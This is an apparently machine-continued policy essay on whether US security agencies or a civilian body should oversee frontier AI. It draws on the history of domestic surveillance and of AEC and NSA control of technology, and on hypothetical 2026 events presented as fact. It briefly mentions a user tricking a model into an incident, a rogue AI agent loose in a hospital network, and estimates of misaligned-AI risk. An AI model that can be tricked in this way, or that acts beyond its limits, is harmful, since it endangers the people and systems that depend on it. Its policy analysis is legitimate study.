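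The student probably wouldn't find out. Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal complained in September that federal agencies press companies to keep quiet about subpoenas for customers' data, even though the companies generally have a right to tell those customers. In a letter described in Common Dreams' *Jayapal and Wyden Demand Probe of 'Unlimited Surveillance' and Subpoena Abuses*, the two Democrats wrote that many corporate lawyers treat such a request as an order. An incident report is not a subpoena, and no federal rule appears to require a developer to tell a user that the report includes her conversation.

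Next, the NSA puts the report in a database. No public rule written for AI incident reports appears to confine them to safety work. Two older, general rules limit what the agency can keep. Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, requires intelligence agencies to follow procedures approved by the Attorney General when they keep information about US persons. A later president can change the order without Congress. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal agencies from keeping records of how people use their First Amendment rights, and a conversation about a protest leaflet appears to be such a record. But the act makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. Since the report concerns an attempted crime, a government lawyer could argue that the exception covers the whole file.

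The FBI might then get a copy, perhaps through its seat on the Justice Department's AI task force. Again, no rule specific to AI incident reports seems to prevent the transfer. Hoefer notes that a candid report could be as valuable to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. He means cases against companies, but a prosecutor could also read the users' conversations in the report.

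Finally, the analyst types in the student's name. Since 2024, according to IBTimes UK, the law has required sign-off, a written justification and a record when the FBI runs such a search on messages collected under Section 702. Those requirements do not cover her conversation, which came from a company's report. Hamadanchy argues that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, requires probable cause before agents look for an American's communications, but the agencies do not accept this even for Section 702 data. Only their internal procedures are left to limit the search, and the FBI has broken its own rules in similar circumstances. Hamadanchy's examples of unlawful Section 702 searches include searches for more than 141 people who were protesting the murder of George Floyd.

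AI could make even good search rules easier to get around. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues that using language models for such surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans. In the student's case, an analyst might ask a model to summarise who organised the march, without typing anyone's name. A rule that applies only when someone searches for a named American might not cover that request.

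Supporters of reporting can reply, with good reason, that nobody needs the student's conversation. Hoefer argues that a large collection of reports would help officials see which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and whether a failure is of a new kind. For that, investigators need to know what the model did and how the man tricked it. A law could require developers to remove bystanders' data and bar agencies from reusing the rest for intelligence. These limits would reduce safety very little, so the worked case is a better argument for writing such a law than for keeping the NSA away from incident reports altogether.

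A more cynical reply, and a correct one, is that an agency that wanted to find protesters would have easier ways to do it. Hamadanchy lists the FBI and the Defense Department among the agencies that have bought data, including location records, that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. But chatbot conversations can reveal more than location records, because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics.

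Early access to models carries a similar risk, even when no company shares user data. An agency that received a model with its safeguards off to test its hacking abilities could also use the model to sort through messages the agency already had. Its agreement with the developer would largely determine whether that was allowed.

### Obedience to a president

Trump wrote in his announcement of the Super Intelligence Force that it would report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Intelligence officials can properly follow a president's priorities, but doing so makes their restraint depend partly on his, and on whom he appoints.

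The critics' best example is Bill Pulte, who became acting Director of National Intelligence after Tulsi Gabbard resigned in May 2026 and served until Clayton's confirmation. Pulte ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency and, Hamadanchy says, had no intelligence experience. In that job he had sent the Justice Department criminal referrals against a senator, a state attorney general and a governor of the Federal Reserve, all of whom Hamadanchy describes as Trump's political enemies. EFF noted that the 2004 law creating the director's office requires "extensive national security expertise". If Trump had set up the task force four months earlier and put the same office in charge, Pulte might have chaired it.

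Hamadanchy also warned about Trump's successors, telling members of Congress that powers they tolerate under their own party's president "will be inherited and likely expanded by the next administration".

Civilian agencies obey the president too, which weakens this argument. Pulte made those referrals as head of a civilian housing regulator, and the Commerce Department's testing centre also has problems with White House influence. Moving AI oversight to a civilian department would not by itself stop a president from using it against a company or a critic.

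Giving a civilian regulator the lead instead would probably limit the damage from any abuse. A housing regulator can search mortgage records, for example, while intelligence agencies can search people's messages. If prosecutors bring charges after a regulator's referral, the accused can contest them in open court. Someone whose messages an intelligence agency searches in secret may never learn of the search, and so may never be able to challenge it.

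## The case for a civilian lead with agencies under independent checks

A third position is that trust depends on which body holds a power and who else can see how that body uses it. On this view, a civilian body should lead AI oversight by testing models, receiving incident reports and holding any future power to license or stop a model. The security agencies would keep protecting model weights and would share classified knowledge with the civilian testers. Congress would set up independent checks on both the civilian body and the agencies before giving any of them new powers.

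The parts of this position come from different people, and most of them were writing about how agencies should use AI, not who should supervise its developers. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, for example, would put checks first. It proposes that Congress name certain high-risk areas of government work and require the executive branch to get congressional approval before deploying AI in them. LawAI argues that Congress can't foresee every choice officials will make about these systems, but that relying on the executive's good faith would be unwise.

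Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that intelligence agencies should not "grade their own homework" (*Full Statement of Miranda Bogen*, 2024). She said the board was the only independent agency able to review their AI, because it had technical experts and access to classified information.

A civilian lead would still have to keep some things secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government classifies its methods of assessment but publishes a threshold, such as the length of an encryption key, so a company can tell whether the rules cover its product. She wants the same for frontier models, with a fixed time limit on each review, written reasons for any restriction and a right of appeal.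 If the time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

De Mooy cites two examples from the summer of 2026 of what happens without such rules. An export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and roughly 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models under criteria the government never published.

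The NSA could follow De Mooy's rules too, so the rules alone don't require a civilian lead. Civilian departments can also act abruptly, as the Commerce Department can with export controls. A civilian lead is still preferable because a body without wiretaps or spies can do less harm with what it learns.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former National Security Council lawyer, argues that AI will make the agencies harder to check, a problem she calls the "double black box" in her 2025 book of that title. The outer box is the classification that hides agencies' work from outsiders. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its designers struggle to follow. A senator cleared to learn what an agency had decided might find that nobody there could fully explain the decision.

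AI also moves some legal decisions from lawyers to engineers. In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about the book of the same name, Deeks describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and her colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software to catch speeding drivers. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third worked from detailed instructions. The three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets from the same driving data. The programmers had to settle questions that the law left open, such as whether three seconds of speeding counts.

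Surveillance rules are much vaguer than a speed limit, and an engineer who decides how a model applies them may settle a legal question without any lawyer noticing. Officials have made serious mistakes even without AI. The Miller Center's book excerpt *Losing public law values* reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court.

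Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Deeks, objected that people are black boxes too. He said they often give false reasons for what they did, sometimes without knowing it, and that engineers can train an AI system more directly than a manager can train an employee. He cited self-driving cars, which he said were already far safer than human drivers. Deeks replied that Congress can question an official repeatedly until a truer answer emerges, while an AI system may produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its result.

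Rozenshtein has a point when people can count the mistakes. Crashes are visible, so anyone can compare a self-driving car's record with a human driver's. But someone wrongly flagged by an AI system in a secret database may never find out, so it would be hard to show that the system was more accurate than an analyst.

Deeks assumes in her book that AGI is not imminent. When Rozenshtein asked what would happen if she was wrong, she said she would expect the same problem in a "more magnified" form, with even more power for the agencies that controlled the systems.

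In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) proposes as her main remedy a new law modeled on the covert action statute, which requires the president to approve secret operations abroad and tell selected members of Congress. Before an agency used a high-risk AI tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination" describing the tool, naming the agencies allowed to use it, and stating that the use was lawful and worth the risk. Congressional committees would receive notice soon afterwards and later reports of significant failures. Government lawyers would probably have to examine the tool before the president signed, and the president couldn't easily blame a subordinate for the decision.

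This law would do little about some dangers to civil liberties. Her 2023 proposal covers tools that could start a war, use force, lead directly to detention or prosecution, or damage foreign relations if exposed. A model that summarised who had organised a protest march might do none of these. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, notes that the covert action law deals with separate operations, but an AI system may run all day in the background, so Congress would have to define which of its decisions must be reported. Patel also asks whether legislators and their staff have the expertise to judge what they are told.

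Deeks also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, an expert board that might resemble the PCLOB, and a process in which several agencies review risky tools together. She expects little from the courts because they defer to the executive on national security and have to wait for someone to bring a case.

Because these checks are weak, Deeks looks for help from outsiders: technology companies, foreign allies, and states and cities. *The Double Black Box*, an article she wrote for Just Security before the book, explains that these outsiders have expertise, information or infrastructure that the federal government needs. An ally that shares intelligence with the United States can see some of what American agencies do, and can threaten to stop cooperating. Allies may matter most on China, where Deeks accepts that both American parties might prefer speed to caution.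 She claims only that outsiders "sometimes have some leverage over the executive", according to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), which reports on a lecture in March.

Patel doubts that companies will restrain anyone, because AI developers have pushed hard for the government to use their products and often warn against regulation. Companies' leverage also depends on the government needing them. In late February 2026, Trump announced that the Pentagon would stop working with Anthropic after a dispute, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). Allies could lose leverage in a similar way if superintelligence gave the United States most of the intelligence it now gets from their spies.

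### One project or several

Outsiders would have the least influence over a state project, because no separate company would be building the models. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this problem in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies how societies could prepare for advanced AI. The paper, which they call a "rough research note", compares a single Western project to build AGI with several competing ones on security, racing and concentration of power.

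A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would be a more tempting target, so rivals might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew very large, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects together. Hadshar and Davidson think merging projects would probably keep model weights away from less capable thieves. They are less sure about China, which would have the skill to steal the weights and a stronger motive after a merger. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, though they admit they aren't security experts.

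A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, but regulation could also slow it. Some competition is useful because it gives companies a reason to examine one another's systems and to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on China is much harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead, and therefore more time to pause before building superintelligence. But bureaucracy might slow the project, and China might respond by merging its own efforts or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

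Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose misconduct, and less commercial reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the White House, since "there's only one President". The government could limit the project's legal powers or require it to sell access, but a later government could drop these policies, whereas competition between projects doesn't depend on the government's goodwill in the same way.

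They guess that a single project would probably be harmful overall because of this concentration of power, but they stress how unsure they are. They also put the risk from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for slower, more careful development, but would also have to believe that China would not respond by racing harder.

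They conclude that designing projects well matters more than how many there are. For example, a single project could train the basic models and test them for safety, then let private companies adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could compete but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second arrangement fits a civilian lead well, because the body that grants approval wouldn't run the models.

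### Objections from both sides

Supporters of a security lead can argue that a civilian body would lack access to secrets and act more slowly, because it would have to ask the NSA which flaws foreign spies were exploiting and wait for each answer. CNAS, a national security think tank, already expects "ongoing friction" between the agencies that share the work under the June order (CNAS 2026).

One of them, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, is also weak. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Trump administration has removed a third of CISA's workforce and almost all of its senior career officials. The NSA escaped steep cuts but lost leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge.

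More money and staff with security clearances would solve much of this, though not quickly. Licensing decisions can usually take weeks, but an AI agent loose in a hospital's network may need a response within the hour. Congress could let the NSA act immediately in such emergencies and require the civilian body to confirm or reverse the agency's decision within days.

Critics of the agencies worry instead that the civilian body could be a front, announcing decisions the NSA or the White House had already made and reassuring the public without protecting anyone. Some evidence supports this. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd is a Republican, so the concern isn't limited to Trump's opponents. To avoid becoming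 a front, a civilian body would need its own experts with clearance to question what the NSA told it, and a legal right to publish its conclusions without White House permission.

Insisting on checks first could also leave nobody in charge for years. Congress might fail to agree, or the president might veto the bill, while agencies gained influence through executive orders, which need no vote. A sensible compromise would let voluntary testing and the protection of model weights continue, but withhold the powers that could do the most damage, such as licensing models or running them inside government, until the checks are in place.

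### Where the three positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions:

1. Have the agencies' abuses at home been a lasting pattern? If the reforms of the 1970s largely ended them, the case for a security lead is much stronger. If similar abuses keep returning under new rules, Congress should expect them with AI too.
2. Does overseeing a technology differ from spying on people? Someone can guard a data centre without reading anyone's messages, but incident reports and customer records may contain them. How security bodies behaved when they supervised earlier technologies is useful evidence here.
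3. Can legislatures and courts correct an agency that breaks the rules? Supporters of a security lead rely on them to catch abuses. So do supporters of a civilian lead, who need Congress to create the new body and protect its budget.
4. Does AI remove old limits on abuse? Watching a whole population used to take a large staff, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If software can do most of the work, the agencies' past record may make the danger look smaller than it is.
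5. Can companies refuse? If a developer can turn down an unlawful or dangerous request and survive, there is a good reason to keep models in private hands. If the government can punish it into agreeing, or simply switch to another supplier, outsiders are a much weaker check than Deeks hopes.
6. Do safeguards survive a hostile government? Supporters of a civilian lead have the most at stake here, because they would rely on boards and rules that a president might try to dismiss or rewrite.

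## Have the agencies' abuses at home been a lasting pattern?

Most of the evidence about domestic spying before the reforms of the 1970s comes from the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry chaired by Frank Church of Idaho. The Senate created it in January 1975 by 82 votes to 4, and its staff conducted 800 witness interviews over sixteen months, according to *Statement of Kia Hamadanchy* (Hamadanchy, 2026), ACLU testimony to a House task force. Both parties supported all 14 of the committee's reports.

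The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) credits intelligence work with preventing bombings and catching foreign spies. It also distinguishes secret programmes from open government abuses, such as the detention of 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War. People in the camps knew who had put them there and could go to court, while someone who lost a job because of an anonymous letter from the FBI might never suspect the government.

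### Telegrams and watch lists

During World War II, telegraph companies gave military intelligence copies of foreign telegrams. In August 1945, the Army asked three companies to continue in peacetime so that it could read foreign governments' messages. Their lawyers advised that the plan would be illegal. The companies agreed anyway, provided that the Attorney General promised to protect them from lawsuits, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. The NSA took over the program, known as Operation SHAMROCK, after President Truman created the agency in 1952.

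L. Britt Snider, the committee lawyer who investigated SHAMROCK, found that its legal basis was even weaker than the companies had hoped. His *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (Snider, 1999) describes Army memoranda showing that the copying began without an opinion from the Attorney General. In 1947, Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave the companies assurances but warned that he couldn't bind his successors. The next year he quietly asked the chairmen of the House and Senate judiciary committees to change the law to make the companies' help clearly legal. The amendment never reached a vote in either chamber, and SHAMROCK ran for another 27 years.

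Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, admitted that staff had sometimes used Americans' names to pick out messages, although an NSA official told Snider that in practice nobody looked at Americans' telegrams. The committee estimated that in later years NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. Company witnesses told Snider they had assumed the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence, and none knew of their company ever asking the agency to promise this. An AI developer could make the same mistake today if it sends the government an incident report without asking for a promise about how the report will be used.

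The NSA used watch lists of names to select messages from everything it intercepted. In the early 1960s, the few Americans on these lists were mostly there in connection with travel to Cuba or threats to the president. In October 1967, an Army general asked the NSA whether foreign governments were influencing "peace" groups and "Black Power" organisations. A senior NSA official later testified that he had never seen such a request before.

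Between 1967 and 1973 about 1,200 American names appeared on this list. The FBI supplied roughly 950 of them. In 1969 the NSA codenamed the work MINARET and wrote a charter for it. By then Americans could be listed without a suspected foreign connection, since the charter also covered people whose activities "may result in civil disturbances". The agency sent out about 2,000 reports. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for or control of the protesters.

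The NSA knew this was unusual work. It left its name off the reports, gave them no serial numbers and did not file them with its other intelligence. Its deputy director, Benson Buffham, testified that he believed intercepting messages between two Americans was outside the agency's mission.

A separate watch list began when the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs wanted to monitor drug dealers who were arranging deals from public telephones in New York. The bureau had decided that it couldn't legally tap the phones, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international lines instead and supplied the names of 450 Americans. Monitoring those lines gave the NSA access to calls from all over the country. The case matters for proposals to have a civilian body lead AI oversight, because a civilian agency that works closely with the NSA can use it to get around limits on its own powers.

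Checks inside the government eventually ended the watch lists. In 1973 Henry Petersen, a senior Justice Department official, discovered the programme while asking about electronic surveillance in a criminal case. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the lists were of "questionable legality", and the agency's new director, Lew Allen, who already had doubts, stopped them, but nobody told the public.

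### Letters

The CIA began its mail program in New York to learn about Soviet espionage. In 1952 the agency asked postal officials for permission to look at the outside of envelopes going to and from the Soviet Union. The Rockefeller Commission's *The CIA's Mail Intercepts* shows that the agency's own planning memorandum had already proposed gradually extending the work to get "every drop of potential information". (President Gerald Ford appointed the commission to investigate the CIA's activities at home.) By the end of 1953 CIA officers were opening some of the letters, and by 1959 they were opening more than 13,000 a year.

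The watch list for letters held about 300 names on average, a third of them supplied by the FBI. It grew to include 41 Americans whom the CIA was watching as dissidents. The Washington Post (1975) reported that CIA officers also opened letters to or from elected politicians, including Richard Nixon and Hubert Humphrey.

CIA officials knew they were breaking the law. A 1962 memorandum said that no legal excuse was available and that the agency might have to find "a scapegoat" if the facts came out. Two years earlier, the agency's inspector general had reviewed the office running the project and recommended preparing a cover story, without questioning whether the work was legal. Postmaster General Edward Day testified that when the CIA's director came to tell him something "very secret" in 1961, he replied that he would rather not know.

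In 1970 the heads of the CIA and FBI signed a document for President Nixon that acknowledged mail opening was illegal but falsely claimed it had stopped. They proposed starting it again. Nixon approved, then changed his mind five days later, but the CIA kept opening letters until 1973.

The FBI also ran mail-opening programmes, which it ended in 1966. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the FBI and CIA together ran twelve such programmes between 1940 and 1973.

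### Protesters and Martin Luther King

CHAOS, the CIA's main programme against American dissent, began in 1967 because the White House wanted to know whether foreigners were behind the protests. The Church Committee's *Operation CHAOS* describes a mission broad enough to cover racial, antiwar and other protest, including the women's movement. The CIA listed about 300,000 people in a computer index and opened separate files on some 7,200 Americans.

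Besides collecting information, the FBI ran secret operations to disrupt political groups and "neutralize" people it considered dangerous. The program, called COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), began in 1956 with the Communist Party, partly because Supreme Court rulings had made it harder for the government to act against dissidents openly. Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO* lists the later targets: the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan in 1964, Black nationalist groups in 1967, and the New Left, which included antiwar and religious groups, in 1968.

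FBI agents wrote anonymous letters to employers to get people fired, and to spouses to break up marriages. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as government informants, which could get them attacked. The FBI also sent the leader of a Chicago gang an anonymous letter saying that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists "Maintaining the Existing Social and Political Order" among the programme's purposes, alongside national security and preventing violence.

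The FBI's investigation of Martin Luther King began as a security inquiry and turned into an attack on a political leader. In 1962 the bureau began investigating King's organisation because it suspected that two of his advisers were Communists, according to the House assassinations committee's report in the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. After his "I have a dream" speech in August 1963, the bureau's intelligence division called him the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". The bureau soon decided to destroy his influence and choose a leader to replace him.

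FBI agents bugged King's hotel rooms and mailed him a recording, with a note that he and his advisers understood as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. The bureau tried to discredit him with churches, universities, the press and foreign heads of state. In 1968, the year he died, FBI headquarters still worried that he might give up nonviolence and unite Black nationalists. The Church Committee noted that the FBI was attacking him while he was nonviolent to guard against that possibility.

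The former head of the FBI's Intelligence Division testified that in ten years he never heard anyone ask whether a course of action was lawful or ethical. Presidents of both parties benefited from the bureau's work. Franklin Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy, and Lyndon Johnson had it check on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election.

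### After September 11

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept, without a warrant, certain calls and emails between the United States and other countries. The programme, codenamed Stellar Wind, was meant to find members of al-Qaeda and their associates. It also collected phone and email records in bulk, including those of people with no known connection to terrorism.

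Congress passed the 1978 surveillance law, FISA, to prevent such abuses. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Strengthening Intelligence Oversight* (2015), which former Church Committee staff endorsed, argues that the agencies defied Congress's intent that FISA be the "exclusive means" of collecting foreign intelligence inside the country. Justice Department lawyers had advised that the president's powers as commander-in-chief allowed collection outside FISA. In 2004 the department's new leaders disagreed about part of the surveillance programme. President Bush renewed it without their approval, then changed it after several of them prepared to resign.

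The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. In January 2007 the administration placed the remaining interception under the surveillance court's authority.

The bulk collection of phone records lasted longer. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. From 2006 the surveillance court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to an investigation. USA Today reported on the collection in May 2006, but the government did not confirm it until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order in June 2013. After other courts had begun to question the programme, Congress ended it with a law that took effect in November 2015.

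### How long the public took to find out

The table shows how many years passed between the start of each programme and the first substantial public report of it. The phone records programme began as part of Stellar Wind but is listed separately.

| Programme | Original purpose and claimed authority | How the targets widened | Scale | Start and end | Exposure | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
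| SHAMROCK (Army, then NSA) | Foreign governments' telegrams; private assurances from defence secretaries | Americans' telegrams, sorted by watch-list names | Millions of telegrams | August 1945 to May 1975 | Press leak, August 1975, then Senate committee | 30 |
| CIA mail opening, New York | Soviet espionage; no legal basis, by the CIA's own account | American dissidents and politicians | Nearly 250,000 letters in all CIA mail programmes | 1952 to 1973 | Press and presidential commission, 1974–75 | 22 |
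| COINTELPRO (FBI) | Communist Party; the FBI's own claim to protect domestic security | Civil rights, Black nationalist, antiwar and white supremacist groups | Five sets of target groups | 1956 to 1971 | Burglary of an FBI office, 1971 | 15 |
| Watch lists, later MINARET (NSA) | Cuba travel and threats to the president; requests from other agencies | Antiwar and civil rights activists | About 1,200 American names | About 1962 to 1973 | Press leak, August 1975, then Senate committee | 13 |
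| CHAOS (CIA) | Foreign links to protest; White House demand | Protest movements in general | 300,000 people indexed | 1967 to 1973 | Press, December 1974 | 7 |
| Stellar Wind (NSA) | Al-Qaeda; the president's war powers | Bulk records of people under no suspicion | Thousands of phone numbers and email addresses, plus bulk records | October 2001 to January 2007 | Press, December 2005 | 4 |
| Phone records (NSA) | Terrorists' contacts; presidential order, then Section 215 | Bulk collection from the start | Millions of people's calls | October 2001 to November 2015 | Contractor's leak, June 2013 | 12 |

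The median is 13 years. Some of the figures depend on the choice of start and end dates. The watch lists stayed hidden for only eight years if the count starts with the Army's request in 1967, and the phone records for less than five if the 2006 newspaper report counts as exposure. The August 1945 start date for SHAMROCK comes from the Church Committee's chapter on the NSA, which Snider revised after seeing the Army's papers. The committee's main volume gives 1947.

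Reporters, usually with help from leakers, exposed most of these programmes. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO by stealing files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. No inspector general was the first to tell the public about any of the programmes. In 1973 the CIA's director ordered an internal record of the agency's own misdeeds, which ran to about 800 pages and became known as the "family jewels". Two years later, the committee's investigators found their first clues to SHAMROCK and the watch lists in that document.

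Until then Snider and a colleague, Peter Fenn, had learned little about the NSA. The Congressional Research Service supplied an inaccurate magazine article and one paragraph from a government manual. The Senate committees that funded the agency had budget figures but knew of no abuses, and former employees complained about parking spaces.

The table leaves out any programme that nobody has discovered, so it probably understates how long agencies can keep secrets. Even a successful investigation can miss a great deal. The NSA had already destroyed its watch-list material from 1967 to 1969. A Defense Department lawyer told Snider about a newly found file on SHAMROCK in March 1976, when the committee was writing its final report, and nine more documents turned up the next month. The table is also biased towards abusive programmes, because investigators look hardest where they suspect wrongdoing.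 It therefore can't show what share of the agencies' programmes were abusive.

### Does abuse return whenever there is a threat and secrecy?

The Church Committee described a "consistent pattern" in which intelligence programmes with limited goals grew to cover the lawful activities of citizens. One witness, who in 1970 had coordinated a plan for more illegal spying, said an agency could move from targeting "the kid with a bomb" to targeting one with a picket sign, and then one with the wrong candidate's bumper sticker.

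The programmes in the table fit this well. Collecting foreign telegrams led to collecting Americans' telegrams, and monitoring threats to the president led to monitoring civil rights groups. Stellar Wind fits too, since despite the reforms of the 1970s, a search for al-Qaeda's associates produced a database of millions of people's call records.

But threat and secrecy were present throughout the Cold War, so they don't explain why domestic spying expanded so much in 1967 or shrank so much in 1973. Pressure from the White House also seems to have mattered. In 1967 it wanted proof of foreign influence on protests. In 1973 Nixon was fighting to stay in office during the Watergate scandal, and the watch lists, the CIA's mail opening and CHAOS all ended. Agency officials may have become more worried about the law or about getting caught.

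The quieter years after the reforms also count against the idea that abuse is inevitable. Snider, who later became the CIA's inspector general, wrote that the investigation led the NSA to adopt strict rules and that the agency had been "especially scrupulous" about Americans' communications. His opinion carries some weight because he had investigated the agency. But he published it in the winter of 1999–2000, less than two years before Stellar Wind. The rules he admired seem to have worked until a president facing a serious threat decided they didn't bind him.

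The FBI's record in those years was worse. In the 1980s it ran a terrorism investigation of Americans who opposed US policy in El Salvador. The investigation spread to many other groups, and the FBI's director later admitted that it had been badly handled.

Even a serious threat does not make all this spying useful. Congress's auditors estimated that only 1.3% of the FBI's 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction. In about 2%, the FBI learned of any activity, legal or illegal, in advance. An agency that finds nothing may take this as a reason to look harder, and so keep watching lawful groups for years. The FBI investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a leading civil rights group, for more than 25 years over suspected Communist connections, although a report in the first year had found that the group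 tended to avoid Communists.

### Were the later cases milder?

The best argument for trusting the agencies more today is that nobody has found a modern campaign like the one against King. Bush's programmes were aimed at terrorists, and there is no good evidence that the NSA used them to break up marriages or help the president win an election. The phone records programme also had court approval for its last nine years, which no programme the Church Committee exposed ever had.

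This is a real improvement, especially for people who are politically active. Reading a stranger's call records is bad, but trying to drive someone to suicide is much worse. But the later surveillance reached far more people. The watch lists of the 1960s and 1970s targeted specific names, while the phone records programme took in every customer of the phone companies it covered. If a later president wanted information on his opponents, the agencies would already have collected much of it.

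Legal advice is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Officials also sought legal cover before the reforms. In 1954 the Attorney General told the FBI that a Supreme Court decision against hidden microphones did not apply to national security cases. After 2001 a few lawyers wrote secret opinions that outsiders couldn't challenge. When the Justice Department's leaders refused to sign off, the president went ahead for a time, but their refusal did force changes. Such a legal objection would probably have been unfamiliar to the FBI official who never heard anyone ask about the law.

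The claim that agencies have stopped watching political opponents is harder to defend. Besides the George Floyd protesters, Hamadanchy lists improper FBI searches of Section 702 data for members of Congress and their donors, journalists, and more than 20,000 people associated with the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. These searches happened under presidents of both parties and affected people on both sides of politics. Hamadanchy writes as an advocate, and he does not show that the FBI used the results to harm anyone. Some agents may have been careless or misunderstood the rules. Their searches would then differ in purpose from COINTELPRO, but that would do little to reassure the people they searched for.

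In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office circulated reports on two journalists because they had published its leaked documents. The press found out within weeks, whereas the CIA's mail opening took 22 years to expose. The department stopped the practice, and the office's head lost his post.

A later case is more disputed. In October 2025 Republican senator Chuck Grassley released an FBI document about the phone records of eight Republican senators. Agents had obtained the records in 2023 while investigating attempts to overturn the 2020 election. Republicans called it political spying. Lawyers for Jack Smith, the special counsel in charge, said obtaining the records was lawful and proper. The records did not include the content of any calls, and prosecutors sometimes have good reason to investigate politicians. But nobody had told the senators about the search, so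 they could not easily contest it, and the dispute began more than two years later.

These cases make it unlikely that the reforms ended political surveillance, but they are much less serious than what the FBI did to King. They are also only the cases that have become public. If an agency had started a new programme in 2020 and kept it secret for as long as the median one in the table, the public would learn of it in 2033.

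## What happened when security bodies oversaw nuclear research and cryptography

Supporters of having security agencies lead oversight can fairly object that opening people's letters is a different job from supervising a technology. The United States has twice given bodies with a security mission a large say over a sensitive technology, first nuclear energy and then encryption. Both bodies also had their own interests in the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated the safety of nuclear power while promoting it and building nuclear weapons. The NSA advised on the codes that protect civilian data while breaking codes to collect intelligence.

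The AEC was not strictly a security agency. *Security Classification of Information* explains that Congress created it to take atomic energy away from the Army, which had run the Manhattan Project, and put five civilian commissioners in charge. Its record is therefore as much a problem for supporters of civilian leadership as for opponents.

### Secret from creation

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress acknowledged that nobody could yet predict how civilian atomic energy would affect society. An early draft called for releasing information about atomic energy "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress replaced that section with one called "Control of Information" before the bill reached President Truman. The new section classified nearly all information about making atomic weapons and producing or using their fuel as "restricted data".

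People later called such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, without any official having to classify it. Even a physicist with no government job could create a state secret. In 1979 the government used the rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the author had no security clearance. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether Congress can make a citizen's own ideas secret.

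### Experiments on people

In the 1940s, government-backed doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn what the metal might do to workers on the bomb. In December 1946, a Manhattan Project medical official recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients, since the rules allowed it. The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the project the following month and refused.

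*The AEC's Reaction*, part of the 1995 report by the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) officer who reviewed the paper. He feared "a very poor effect on the public" and "a devastating lawsuit". The scientists later wrote a fuller report, which became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public couldn't get it until 1971.

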